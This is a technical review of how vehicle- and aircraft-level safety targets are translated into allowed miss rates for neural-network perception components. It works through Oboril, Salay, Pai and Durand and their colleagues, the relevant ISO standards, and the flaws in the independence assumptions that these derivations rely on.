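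Assume that every failure causes equal harm and that the vehicle meets pedestrians at the earlier rate of 0.1 encounters per hour. If one encounter in 200 involves a child in poor light, these encounters could cause at most 5 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour. That is 10,000 times the perception budget of 5 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, so this slice needs its own test. If one encounter in ten million involves a person in a particular carnival costume, the maximum is 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, a fifth of the budget, and engineers could reasonably leave this slice out.

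Engineers could not leave out a hundred such costumes, because the ceilings would add up to 20 times the budget. Since many negligible slices can add up to a large risk, engineers should put everything they do not test separately into one remaining slice with its own limit. Testing that slice requires recordings of unusual objects in general, and a rarity measure like that of Jiang and colleagues could help collect them.

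Low severity is also a reason to disregard some weak slices. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues judged the poor result on degenerative joint disease unlikely to matter, because the disease is rarely an urgent finding. The pneumothorax result concerned them much more, although the overall score there was only slightly lower. Similarly, a detector that misses parked trailers behind a fence needs less attention than one that misses wheelchair users on crossings.

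A weakness is more likely to be real and to recur if it has a physical cause. For example, black paint absorbs laser light, a chain is thin, and a distant child covers few pixels. Knowing the cause also helps engineers choose a remedy. More training examples or a heavier training penalty may help with unusual shapes, while a detector that gets almost no signal from a chain needs a different sensor. But engineers can only list the causes they know of. Nobody had listed the drain on the X-rays until a radiologist read through the errors, so error reviews have to continue after the list is complete.

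## From a vehicle's crash target to a perception error rate

The perception budget used so far, 5 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, was invented. To derive a real one, engineers need a limit on crashes for the whole vehicle and a way to calculate the detector's allowable error rate from that limit.

### Choosing the vehicle-level target

Human driving is the usual benchmark. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) cites a German ethics commission, which held that licensing automated cars is justifiable only if they promise to do less harm than human drivers. In 2019, people drove 252.8 billion km on German motorways and had 19,980 accidents that the paper counts as severe or fatal. At an average of 100 km/h, that is one accident every 1.3 × 10⁵ hours. This is the mean time between failures (MTBF), the inverse of the collision rate. Oboril and colleagues put the human figure at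 about 10⁵ hours and want an automated car to be 10 to 100 times better, so their target is one collision in 10⁶ to 10⁷ hours.

The human benchmark depends heavily on what counts as a severe accident. If only a quarter of the 19,980 accidents counted, the human rate would be one severe accident in 5 × 10⁵ hours, and a car with one collision in 10⁶ hours would be only twice as good as a human. The average also includes drunk drivers, old cars and bad weather. An automated taxi that stays off the road in snow drives in easier conditions, so it could match the human average and still be worse than a sober person driving on the same days.

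Engineers can also derive the target from other principles. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) mentions minimum endogenous mortality, which ties acceptable risk to the natural death rate of the healthiest age group. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) suggests requiring a system to be at least as safe overall as a human or an existing system without machine learning, but adds that no generic answer exists yet.

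Kläs and colleagues want developers to meet the target and also to show separately that they have removed faults as far as is reasonably practicable. They add this requirement because a poor network might easily meet a loose target, such as one for a function that warns about a minor danger.

### Multiplying errors by exposure

Oboril and colleagues call a perception error safety-relevant if it changes the planner's safety decision, so that the car makes an unnecessary emergency manoeuvre or fails to make a necessary one. For a car following another, they compare the gap with the safe distance from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Suppose the safe distance is 60 m and the vehicle ahead is 50 m away. If the detector places it at 65 m, the planner does not brake, so the error is safety-relevant. If the detector places it at 55 m, the planner still brakes, so the error is not safety-relevant.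 They treat a missed vehicle as infinitely far away.

With $F$ as the number of collisions per hour, the model is

$$F = e_1 s_1 + e_2 s_2 .$$

Here $e_1$ is the hourly rate of errors that exaggerate the danger, such as false alarms, and $e_2$ is the hourly rate of errors that understate it, such as misses. $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the shares of time the car spends in situations where an error of the first or second type, respectively, would cause a collision. The full model calculates this sum for each speed range on each type of road, multiplies it by the share of driving time spent there, and adds the results.

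Oboril and colleagues analysed one case, following another vehicle on a motorway. They left out false alarms, because one that caused a full second of hard braking at 130 km/h would lead to a severe collision only if the vehicle behind were less than 20 m away. To estimate exposure to situations where a miss would be dangerous, they used HighD, 150 hours of drone recordings of German motorways. They treated a situation as dangerous if the vehicle ahead was braking or the following car was less than five seconds from hitting it.

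| Speed | Share of driving time | Share of that time in dangerous situations | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 100 km/h | 23.4% | 30.8% | 7.2% |
| 100 to 130 km/h | 64.0% | 17.6% | 11.3% |
| 130 to 180 km/h | 12.6% | 11.5% | 1.4% |
| All | 100% | | 19.9% |

If misses are equally frequent at all speeds, one collision in 10⁶ hours allows 10⁻⁶/0.199, or 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ misses per hour. That is one severe miss in 200,000 hours. (The paper prints the total exposure once as 0.176, which is the value for the middle speed range, but its results match 0.199.)

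The paper's introduction requires an error rate below 10⁻⁵ without giving a unit, but the results and conclusion show that it means errors per hour. A detector that made 10⁻⁵ errors per frame at ten frames a second would make one every 2.8 hours, rather than one every 100,000 hours. The requirement is also rounded, and at 10⁻⁵ errors per hour the model predicts a collision every 500,000 hours, twice as often as the target allows.

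The same formula can estimate a collision rate from a detector's measured errors. Oboril and colleagues ran the lidar detector PointPillars on 1.4 hours of recordings from the Lyft dataset and found three severe misses, which lasted 17 frames in all. They counted every frame as a new error, which gives 12.1 errors per hour (the paper prints "per second"), and calculated a collision about every 0.4 hours. If they had counted three errors instead of 17, the interval would be about 2.3 hours, so the model needs a rule for counting misses that persist across frames, which they leave to future work. The result is not an estimate for any real car, because it comes from a single academic detector and the calculation assumed that every missed vehicle was standing still while the car drove at the speed limit.

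The definition of a safety-relevant error makes it easy to count exposure twice. A miss can change the planner's decision only when the gap is already unsafe. If developers count such misses on real drives and divide by all the hours driven, the result already reflects how rare unsafe gaps are. Multiplying it by 0.199 would understate the collision rate by a factor of about five. They should divide by the hours spent in dangerous situations, or count every miss that would be severe under worst-case assumptions, as in the Lyft test.

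### Dividing the crash bound among patterns of error

A single limit on misses gives developers little guidance about which misses to remove. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) divides the limit further. It proposes a template for a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The main claim in the template is that the probability of a crash caused by one perception component's errors, at any given moment of driving, does not exceed a set limit, assuming the rest of the vehicle works as designed.

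Engineers first divide this limit among hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern combines a driving scenario with all the sequences of perception errors that would cause a crash in it. For example, one pattern covers a car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic, where the detector misses an approaching car, or misjudges its position, for long enough that the planner starts the turn. The patterns must not overlap, so that no crash is counted twice. When two scenarios can occur together, engineers therefore create a separate pattern for the combination. They also set aside part of the limit for crashes that no pattern covers.

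Each pattern's share is the product of its exposure, the rate of its error sequences and the probability that such a sequence ends in a crash. The error rate depends on conditions such as rain or darkness, which Salay and colleagues call perception-only conditions because they affect what the sensors see and not how the car moves. The whole calculation is

$$P(\text{crash}) \le r + \sum_i x_i\, c_i \sum_j q_{ij}\, u_{ij},$$

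where $r$ is the part set aside, $x_i$ the exposure to scenario $i$, $c_i$ the probability of a crash once the errors have occurred, $q_{ij}$ the share of the scenario that takes place in condition $j$, and $u_{ij}$ the probability of a hazardous error sequence in that condition. Weather records could supply the frequency of rain, and sales figures the frequency of car colours.

A detector makes errors frame by frame, so the last step links the probability of a hazardous sequence to the miss rate in single frames. This link can differ between conditions. Salay and colleagues suggest that position errors caused by rain may be independent from frame to frame, while errors caused by a reflective car body will recur for as long as the car is in view.

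The argument also needs evidence that no other error sequence can cause a crash in the scenario. Engineers can look for unlisted sequences by analysing how each part might fail, or by simulating random drives and checking that every crash contains a listed sequence.

### A stationary car ahead

Salay and colleagues worked through one pattern, in which the car approaches a stationary vehicle in its lane at up to 40 km/h. PointPillars processes ten lidar scans a second, and the tracker drops an object after nine consecutive misses. From physics calculations and simulations, they found that the shortest dangerous interruption of braking lasts 0.48 s and begins 19.65 m from the stationary vehicle. That is five more frames, so a crash requires at least 14 misses, as in the earlier examples. The longest approach has 55 frames. If misses are independent and each frame has a miss probability $p$,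 the probability of at least 14 is

$$u=\sum_{l=14}^{55}\binom{55}{l}p^{l}(1-p)^{55-l}.$$

They estimated $p$ on frames from the KITTI dataset that showed a car directly ahead, and treated crowded scenes (more than ten objects within 40 m) as a separate condition. To allow for sampling error, they used the upper ends of the 99% confidence intervals for $p$ and for the share of crowded scenes.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
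|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on miss rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of at least 14 misses | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper limit on share of driving | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

The two contributions add up to about 10⁻⁴, or one crash in 10,000 approaches. Salay and colleagues cautiously assume a stationary car at every junction, with junctions 500 m apart. The approaching car travels 1.11 m per frame, so the exposure is 1.11/500, or 0.0022 approaches per frame. Multiplying this by 10⁻⁴ gives about 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame.

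This number is a probability per frame, although it looks like the hourly collision targets above. At the car's 36,000 frames per hour, it comes to about 0.008 crashes per hour, or one every 126 hours. The calculation therefore falls far short of supporting a target of one crash in 10⁶ hours, even for this one pattern.

Almost 90% of the bound comes from crowded scenes, even though the detector missed a smaller share of cars there than elsewhere. The upper limit on the miss rate is far above the measured rate because there are only 67 frames. If the true rate were 4.5%, the probability of 14 misses would be about 10⁻⁷, roughly 20,000 times lower than the value in the table. More recordings of crowded scenes might lower the bound substantially without any change to the detector.

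Engineers can also use the template to work down from a target. Suppose the target is 10⁻⁶ crashes per hour and they allot a tenth of it to crashes with stationary cars. At 80 approaches per hour, the probability of a crash may be at most 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ per approach, and the formula for $u$ gives a maximum miss rate of about 3.2% per frame. The measured rate in ordinary scenes was 5.2%, so a modest improvement would seem enough to limit such crashes to one in ten million hours.

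That conclusion is not credible, because it depends on misses being independent. If the detector always missed one stationary vehicle in a million, those vehicles alone would exceed the allotment by a factor of 800. Salay and colleagues accept that unusual cars need a different formula.

The formula also makes a simplification that has the opposite effect, counting any 14 misses as a crash even though the tracker would bridge scattered ones. If misses were independent at a rate of 6.7%, the probability of 14 in a row would be about 10⁻¹⁵. The calculated probability may therefore be much too high for ordinary cars and much too low for unusual ones, and the case study has no data on which effect is larger.

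### Scores that count only hazardous errors

The per-frame miss rate in the case study is an example of what Salay and colleagues call a risk-aware performance metric. For one scenario, one condition and one kind of hazardous error, it is

$$m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)} \mathbf{1}\bigl[C(x)\in H(y)\bigr],$$

where $x$ is one of $N$ sensor frames from that scenario and condition, $y$ the true objects in it, $C(x)$ the detector's output and $H(y)$ the set of outputs that contain the hazardous error. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. (The published formula has "not in" where the case study needs "in".)

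For the stationary car, $H(y)$ contains every output that leaves out the vehicle directly ahead. A frame counts as a failure if the detector misses that vehicle, even if it finds 30 other objects. Missing three parked cars and a cyclist on a side path adds nothing to the score if the detector finds the vehicle ahead. A score for the left turn would count errors on approaching cars instead.

The criticality weights described earlier also give dangerous errors more weight, but their scale is arbitrary. The crash calculation uses $m$ directly, so engineers can work out how low $m$ has to be. When they retrain the network, they only need to recompute these scores on the same test sets, and the rest of the argument usually still holds. To cover several levels of injury, Salay and colleagues suggest making a separate argument for each level, with its own limits. In the left turn, for example, a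 faster oncoming car would do more harm, and fewer missed frames might be enough to cause a crash.

This approach requires many scores. Twenty scenarios, ten conditions and two kinds of error would need 400, each with enough recordings to estimate it. In the case study, Salay and colleagues reduced the data they needed by including all vehicles ahead, moving or stationary, at any distance. They say that this does not affect performance in single frames. But detectors usually miss more objects at long range, and the dangerous part of this scenario covers only the last 35 m, so a test restricted to that range could give a different miss rate.

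### What the standards require

No published road vehicle standard contains a maximum miss rate for detectors. Carmakers who follow ISO 26262 have to meet numerical targets only for random hardware faults. Kläs and colleagues note that safety standards set no such targets for software. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) concluded in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* that the functional safety standards of the time did not allow for requirements that a component meets only with a certain probability.

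One of their solutions is to add an independent safety monitor, develop it to the integrity level that the function requires, and treat the network as not safety-related. This works where a simple device can check the network's output, but checking whether a detector has overlooked a pedestrian requires another way of finding pedestrians. Kläs and colleagues note that developers can rarely take a learned component out of the safety-critical path altogether. They propose giving the component its own probabilistic target, because a trained network almost certainly retains some faults and testers have good methods for estimating how often those faults will cause failures.

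The next edition of ISO 26262 does not appear to change this. ISO opened a 12-week ballot on a draft of Part 8 on 14 October 2026. The draft covers hazards caused by malfunctions but excludes nominal performance, which is how well a system performs when nothing in it is broken. It therefore does not cover a detector that runs as designed but misses a cyclist.

Such a miss falls under ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality. The current edition, from ISO (2022), covers hazards that arise when a system's specification or performance is insufficient. Developers who follow it set acceptance criteria for how much risk may remain, and validation targets for the evidence needed to show that the criteria are met, such as a number of test hours without a hazardous event. They have to choose and justify the numbers themselves, for instance with a calculation like the ones above. ISO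 began to study a working draft of the next edition on 3 July 2026.

For machine learning, ISO (2024) issued ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification, which is less formal than a full standard. It covers wrong outputs of AI components, systematic errors and random hardware errors, and describes properties that developers can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. It deals with machine learning in general and does not cover deep neural networks in detail.

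The specification is due to be replaced by a full international standard, ISO 8800, whose first part will define terms and concepts. ISO registered the project on 7 October 2026. Work on a related ISO document, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, began in June 2026.

### When errors and dangerous situations coincide

Oboril and colleagues assume that the error rate and the exposure are independent, so they multiply the two. Heavy rain violates this assumption because it impairs sensors and also makes vehicles ahead brake. Dependence can also reduce the risk, because a vehicle close ahead is usually easier to detect than a distant one.

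On the motorway, the true collision rate can be at most 1/0.199, or about five times, the calculated one, because there cannot be more collisions than errors. It would be that high only if every miss happened in a dangerous situation. If misses were three times as frequent in dangerous situations as elsewhere, it would be 2.1 times the calculated rate. But for a situation that takes up one ten-thousandth of driving time, the true rate could be up to 10,000 times the calculated one. Assuming that misses are equally frequent in dangerous situations and elsewhere is therefore tolerable for following traffic on a motorway but not for rare hazards.

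Salay and colleagues avoid the assumption by measuring errors within each scenario and condition. Their example is poor visibility from rain or snow, which is more likely on a slippery road than on a dry one, so engineers cannot use the general frequency of bad weather for a scenario in which the car skids. This works only if developers have enough recordings of each combination, and these are hardest to get for the rare combinations where they matter most.

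### Hazards missing from the list

The sum over patterns covers only the hazards that engineers thought of. To estimate the rest, Salay and colleagues suggest using a US list of pre-crash scenarios that accounts for 99.4% of reported crashes of cars and other light vehicles. The remaining 0.6% could be the basis for the share of the limit reserved for unlisted hazards.

Accidents outside the list are a small share of human drivers' accidents but could be a large share of a much safer car's. If a human has a severe accident every 10⁵ hours and 0.6% of these fall outside the list, the unlisted ones occur at a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. For an automated car, the same rate would be 6% of a target of 10⁻⁶ per hour, but 60% of a target of 10⁻⁷. Automated cars may also crash in ways that people rarely do, such as by hitting a chain across a driveway, and a list of human crashes is a poor guide to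 those.

The template may also omit conditions that matter. It counts every drive that matches no listed condition as normal, so an unlisted cause of misses, such as low sun on a wet road, raises the normal miss rate slightly and goes unnoticed. To find such conditions in the data, Salvi and colleagues train a classifier with readable rules that uses weather, scene, time of day and image quality to predict when a detector will fail. The rules show engineers in which conditions the detector is reliable enough, and the classifier can warn the car while it is driving.

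Kläs and colleagues reserve part of the allowed error rate for use outside the intended conditions. In their example, a network that recognises German stop signs may miss a sign without warning in at most 0.2% of cases. The car might cross into France or meet a new sign design. Nobody can test every such case, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the network fails in all of them. If 0.05% of cases fall outside the intended conditions, the miss rate in normal use may be at most 0.15%. If 0.2% did, no test result could show that the network meets its target.

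### Exposure depends on how the car drives

The drivers in the HighD recordings chose their own speeds and gaps, and an automated car would choose different ones. Of the 19.9% of time in dangerous situations, 17.4 points come from driving close behind a slower vehicle that keeps a constant speed. A car that always slowed down early could avoid nearly all of this, which would cut its exposure to about 2.5% and allow nearly eight times as many misses for the same crash target. But other drivers might cut into the longer gap more often.

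Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that an automated car may behave entirely differently from the drivers in the HighD dataset. They also found that the distribution of speeds still changed considerably with each recording they added, so the dataset does not fully represent even human driving on German motorways.

Perception errors can also create exposure. Suppose the car is catching up with a slow lorry 150 m ahead and the detector misses it. The miss is harmless at first, but the car does not slow down, so the gap closes until the situation is dangerous. The drivers in the recordings generally saw the vehicle ahead and adjusted their speed, so their data contain few such approaches. A calculation that uses human exposure therefore underestimates how often a car with a faulty detector ends up too close.

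Salay and colleagues expect exposure to stay the same when developers replace the detector, unless they designed the car's driving around the detector's weaknesses. For example, a car whose detector does badly on busy roads might avoid them, then return to heavier traffic once it has a better detector. Manufacturers can replace the human data with recordings from their own test cars, but each change to the planner may alter the exposure and therefore the error rate the detector must meet.

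## From an aircraft's safety objective to a neural network's miss rate

Aircraft makers start from published limits on the probability of each degree of harm, whereas carmakers have to choose a crash target and defend it. Such a limit, called a quantitative safety objective, is the highest acceptable average probability of an adverse event, usually per flight hour or per flight. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), Ganesh Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center derives a minimum recall for a neural network from one of these objectives. He believes nobody had made this connection systematically before, although Salay and colleagues had already linked a crash limit for cars to a miss rate per frame.

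### Severity and allowed probability

Engineers list the ways each aircraft function could fail and rate the worst credible effect of each failure. The rating determines the failure's allowed probability and the development assurance level. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) reproduces the usual scale from the main guideline for developing civil aircraft systems.

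| Severity of the failure | Highest probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A |

A minor failure slightly reduces safety margins, slightly increases the crew's workload or causes passengers discomfort. Engineers conventionally apply the probability limit only to hardware, but Pai expects regulators to require both this limit and an assurance level for learned components.

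### A warning about No Entry signs

Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a part of the airport closed to aircraft. A neural network detects No Entry signs in images from a forward-facing camera. Pai adapted the system and its safety assessment from a 2024 case study led by Konstantin Dmitriev of the Technical University of Munich. The system can also brake automatically, but Pai considers only the warning.

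The 2024 case study rated a failure of the warning as minor, because pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves and the system is only a backup. Other engineers could reasonably disagree. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) considered three uses for an earlier sign detector. They gave level D to a display that helps the pilot, level C to a system that warns of hazards or applies the brakes, and level B or A to one that guides an aircraft taxiing by itself. On the usual scale, moving from D to C makes the allowed probability of failure 100 times smaller, even if the network stays the same.

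The minor rating also assumes that the pilot and the camera rarely fail together. But fog or snow on the sign can make both fail at once, leaving the pilot without a warning when it is most needed.

Engineers divide the limit using a fault tree, which starts with an unwanted event at the top and branches down into the failures that could cause it. In Pai's tree, the top event is a malfunction of the warning, either a false warning or a missing one. The causes below it include faults in the flight warning system, in the controller that receives the detector's output, and in the detector itself. The system has a single channel, so any one of these faults is enough to cause a malfunction.

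Such trees conventionally exclude software errors. Pai follows this convention for the ordinary software but adds the detector's insufficient performance as an event with its own probability. He also corrects the 2024 tree, which treated a missing warning as a loss of the function. A warning can be missing while every part of the system is running, so he classes it as a malfunction. This does not change the numbers, because loss and malfunction have the same limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

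The 2024 case study set a budget for missed signs of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. It assumed a four-hour flight, so the budget is 10⁻⁴ per hour, a tenth of the limit for the whole warning. It also assumed two No Entry signs per flight, so the budget for each sign is 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one missed sign in 5,000. Pai gives the 2 × 10⁻⁴ figure sometimes per flight and sometimes per taxi operation. The calculation that follows covers one sign, so "per taxi operation" is right if the aircraft meets one sign while taxiing out and one while taxiing in.

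### Twelve images and six hits

The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots (15.4 m/s), and the system must detect a sign from at most 85 m away. If the pilot takes 3 s to react and the aircraft brakes at 6 m/s², it travels 46 m before braking and 20 m while stopping. That leaves about 19 m, or 1.2 s, for detection. The system bases its decision on 12 images, which fit into this time at about ten images a second.

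The system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If the network misses each image with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of failure is

$$P(\text{sign not confirmed})=\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}\,p^{i}(1-p)^{12-i}.$$

(Pai's paper prints the last exponent as $n-1$, but his results match the correct $n-i$.)

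A miss rate of 0.124 gives a failure probability of 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, which just meets the budget. Pai chooses 0.1 to leave a margin, which lowers the probability to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the budget. He therefore requires the network to miss at most 10% of images that contain a sign, which means a recall of at least 0.9 on the test set.

The allowed miss rate depends on how many hits the system demands.

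| Hits needed out of 12 | Misses that cause failure | Highest miss rate within budget | Failure probability at a miss rate of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 or more | 0.17 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 6 | 7 or more | 0.124 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 7 | 6 or more | 0.083 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

If fewer hits are required, the network can miss signs more often, but a false warning also becomes more likely. Suppose the network mistakes some other red sign for a No Entry sign in 10% of images, and these errors are independent. It would confirm the wrong sign with a probability of 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ if it needed 6 hits, and 4.3 × 10⁻³ if it needed 5. Pai assumes that the airport has nothing the network could mistake for a No Entry sign. He accepts that leaving out false alarms makes his requirements more optimistic than they should be.

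The 2024 case study, as Pai describes it, allowed a miss rate of 0.19 and required 5 hits. It used the Poisson distribution, which approximates the binomial when misses are rare, and acknowledged that the binomial would be more precise. In the binomial formula, a miss rate of 0.19 gives a failure probability of 4.0 × 10⁻⁴, twice the budget. Pai's correction is therefore justified, but it matters less than the assumption of independence in his own calculation.

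### How many test images

A measured miss rate differs from the true one by chance. To limit the difference, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any average of independent samples that lie between 0 and 1. With $\eta$ samples, the probability that the measured and true rates differ by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $\delta = 2e^{-2\eta\varepsilon^2}$. Rearranged, this gives the number of samples needed:

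$$\eta \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

Pai sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.012, half the gap between the miss rate he needs (0.1) and the one that just meets the budget (0.124), and sets $\delta$ to 0.001. These values require 26,393 independent samples. If the network's miss rate on those samples is at most 0.1, its true miss rate is very unlikely to exceed 0.112.

Pai chose $\delta$ to have a similar order of magnitude to the safety objective, which concerns the chance that the system misses a sign. But $\delta$ is the chance that the engineers draw the wrong conclusion from the test. The choice does little harm here, since lowering $\delta$ to 2 × 10⁻⁴ would only raise the number of samples to 31,981. Pai also notes that the inequality is pessimistic and that other methods could need fewer samples. The normal approximation to the binomial gives about 6,800 samples.

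Independence matters more than either choice. The 12 images from one approach to a sign are not 12 independent samples. If the network always found a sign in all of them or in none, 26,393 independent samples would take 26,393 approaches. Even if the engineers measured the miss rate per image perfectly, they could not work out from it alone how often the system fails to confirm a sign, because that also depends on how the misses cluster.

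### When misses come together

Pai says that the images are not independent, since they come from one video of one scene. The 12 images span only 1.2 s, during which the sign grows by about 30% in the picture, so a miss in one image is likely to persist in the next, as it does on the road.

Every row of the table has a miss rate of 0.1, and therefore a recall of 0.9. The rows differ only in how the misses cluster. The second and third rows use the two-state Markov chain described earlier, in which each miss has a fixed probability of being followed by another.

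| How the misses fall | Probability that the system fails to confirm a sign | Compared with the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.005% | a quarter |
| Half of all misses continue into the next image | 1.1% | 54 times |
| Nine in ten misses continue | 8.1% | about 400 times |
| The network finds a sign in all 12 images or in none | 10% | 500 times |
| Seven misses on 17% of approaches, none on the rest | 17% | about 860 times |

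With fully correlated misses, the system misses one sign in ten instead of one in 5,000. The last row shows the highest failure probability possible at this recall, because an average of 1.2 misses in 12 images means that at most 1.2/7, or 17%, of approaches can have seven misses. Haze could produce a similar pattern if the network found the sign only in the last five images whenever the air was not clear.

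The miss rate would have to be at most 0.012% per image, a recall of 99.988%, to keep the failure probability within 2 × 10⁻⁴ however the misses cluster. Real networks probably lie between the extremes, but even the mild clustering in the second row gives a failure probability 54 times the budget. A recall of 0.9 therefore does not show that the system meets its objective.

The binomial formula also makes much stricter budgets look easy to meet. If engineers rated the missing warning as major and cut the budget proportionally, to 2 × 10⁻⁶, the formula would allow a miss rate of 6.2%. If they rated it as catastrophic, the budget would be 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the formula would still allow 1.6%. A network that misses one image in 60 is not good enough for a function whose failure destroys the aircraft. The formula allows such high rates because it treats seven misses in 12 nearly identical images as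 independent events.

### Is random behaviour the worst tolerable case?

Pai defends the assumption by placing a network that errs at random between an ideal network, which is always right, and the worst network, which is always wrong. He argues that because he derived the requirements from random errors, any network that meets them will also meet the safety objective. He calls the requirements the minimum, or the tolerable worst case.

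The argument holds if a network's behaviour can only vary between always right and always wrong, but its errors can also cluster in different ways. A network that misses one sign in ten in every image of that sign, and never misses the others, has a recall of 0.9. It meets every requirement Pai places on miss rate and recall, yet the system fails 500 times as often as allowed. Random errors are therefore not the worst case among networks with this recall.

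A recall of 0.9 is not necessary either. If a network misses exactly six images on every approach, perhaps because the sign is too small in the first six, its recall is only 0.5, but the system still confirms every sign because it needs only six hits.

Pai's stronger defence is that he assumes independence only to set the requirements, not to verify them. Engineers must test the finished component against all ten requirements on real, correlated image sequences. One requirement limits the probability of failing to confirm a sign to 2 × 10⁻⁴. The network that misses every tenth sign would fail that test, so the full procedure is sound. But that limit comes directly from the fault tree, not from the binomial formula.

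The formula does give developers a target before the network exists, when there are no sequences to test. But a recall of 0.9 is much easier to demonstrate than a failure rate of one in 5,000, and an applicant might offer the recall as evidence of the failure rate. Engineers could instead ask developers to report the share of approaches with seven or more misses, separately for clear weather, fog, snow and low sun, as Salay and colleagues separate conditions for cars. The number of approaches needed for testing grows quickly as the allowed failure rate falls.

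Another of Pai's requirements, for single sequences, appears to be too strict. It limits the share of misses in each set of 12 images to 0.187, the binomial mean plus one standard deviation. That allows at most two misses, although the system tolerates six. A network that met the 10% miss rate exactly, with independent misses, would exceed this limit on 11% of approaches.

### Two networks that must agree

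Engineers often deal with an unreliable component by adding another. Dmitriev and colleagues used two networks, YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, developed by different people in different programming languages, with training images from two flight simulators. A monitor forwards a detected sign only if both networks report the same class and their boxes overlap with an IoU of at least 0.32. The designers argue that each network then needs only level D, although the system as a whole meets level C.

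This design protects against a wrong sign, because both networks would have to make the same mistake. It makes a missing warning more likely, because the monitor suppresses the output whenever either network misses. If each network independently misses 10% of images, the pair gives no output for 19% of them. With 6 hits required out of 12, the binomial failure probability rises from 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻³, which is about 14 times the budget. For a warning system, it would be better to respond when either network reports a sign, although this would produce more false warnings.

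Dmitriev and colleagues report an average precision (AP) of 100% for Faster R-CNN on its test set. Their data requirements cover simulated signs 10 to 16 m from the camera, in fair weather, rain, snow and fog. An aircraft at 30 knots needs 20 m to stop even after the pilot starts braking. A perfect score at up to 16 m is therefore no evidence that the network would detect a sign 85 m away, as Pai's system requires.

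### Runway detection during landing

Durand and colleagues, who worked mainly at Xwing, a company developing autonomous cargo aircraft, set notional limits on how often a camera-based landing system may make each kind of error. An erroneous pitch angle is catastrophic, with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per approach, and an erroneous latitude is hazardous, with a limit of 10⁻⁷. Failing to detect the runway is only major, with a limit of 10⁻⁴, because other equipment can guide the aircraft and several checks follow the network.

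The network outputs the four corners of the runway. Conventional software then tracks the corners, calculates the aircraft's position from them and checks for implausible results. The network is again allowed a relatively high error rate because it is one part of a larger system. The allowed rate would be lower if the aircraft had no other source of guidance.

On validation images, the network's average precision was 0.89 for the box around the runway and 0.99 for the corners. Neither number can be converted into a probability of failure per approach. The set reserved for certification has 3,488 real images, but they come from only nine flights, so it is very unlikely to reveal a failure that occurs in one approach in 10,000.

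To estimate the failure probability, Durand and colleagues used an algorithm that searches a simulator for the combinations of distance and glide angle at which the network fails, and weights each combination by how often it occurs. They stopped the search after 33 steps to illustrate a system that misses its target, so the resulting estimate, 5.8 × 10⁻³, does not measure the quality of the network. They suggest that an applicant whose system misses its target could improve the network or switch it on only within two nautical miles of the runway.

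Their comparison of 5.8 × 10⁻³ with 10⁻⁴ also mixes units. The estimate is the probability that the network fails on a random image from the approach, while the budget applies to the whole approach. Under their assumed distribution, 3.8% of images come from more than three nautical miles away. A network that failed on exactly those images would have a failure probability of 3.8%, but it would fail during every approach that began farther out. Whether this matters depends on how long the tracker and the other instruments can work without the network. Engineers need a rule for this, like Pai's six hits in 12 images.

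### Can a network have a failure probability?

Pai's fault tree assigns a probability to something that aviation engineers have always treated like software. Because a trained network is itself deterministic, he defines the probability over the images it meets. If $\Pr(x)$ is the probability that image $x$ occurs in use, and $\mathbf{1}(x)$ is 1 when the network is wrong on it and 0 otherwise, then

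$$P(\text{failure})=\sum_{x}\mathbf{1}(x)\Pr(x).$$

The definition is sound, and it could apply to ordinary software too. But nobody knows $\Pr(x)$. It covers every airport, season and camera angle the aircraft will encounter, and the failure probability, like recall, changes with the mix of conditions. Pai acknowledges this and asks engineers to define the operating conditions carefully and consider how long they will remain stable.

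Two years earlier, Pai had co-written a more sceptical paper with Fenn, Nicholson and others, *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023). They found no broadly accepted way to determine failure rates for learned components and no agreed way to show that such a component was adequately assured. They noted that Cluzeau and others had claimed in 2020 to determine such rates for an aviation application, but withheld the details of the method from the public. They thought a single-channel design with a learned component might be acceptable where safety requirements are minimal, but was unlikely to be acceptable where they are moderate or higher.

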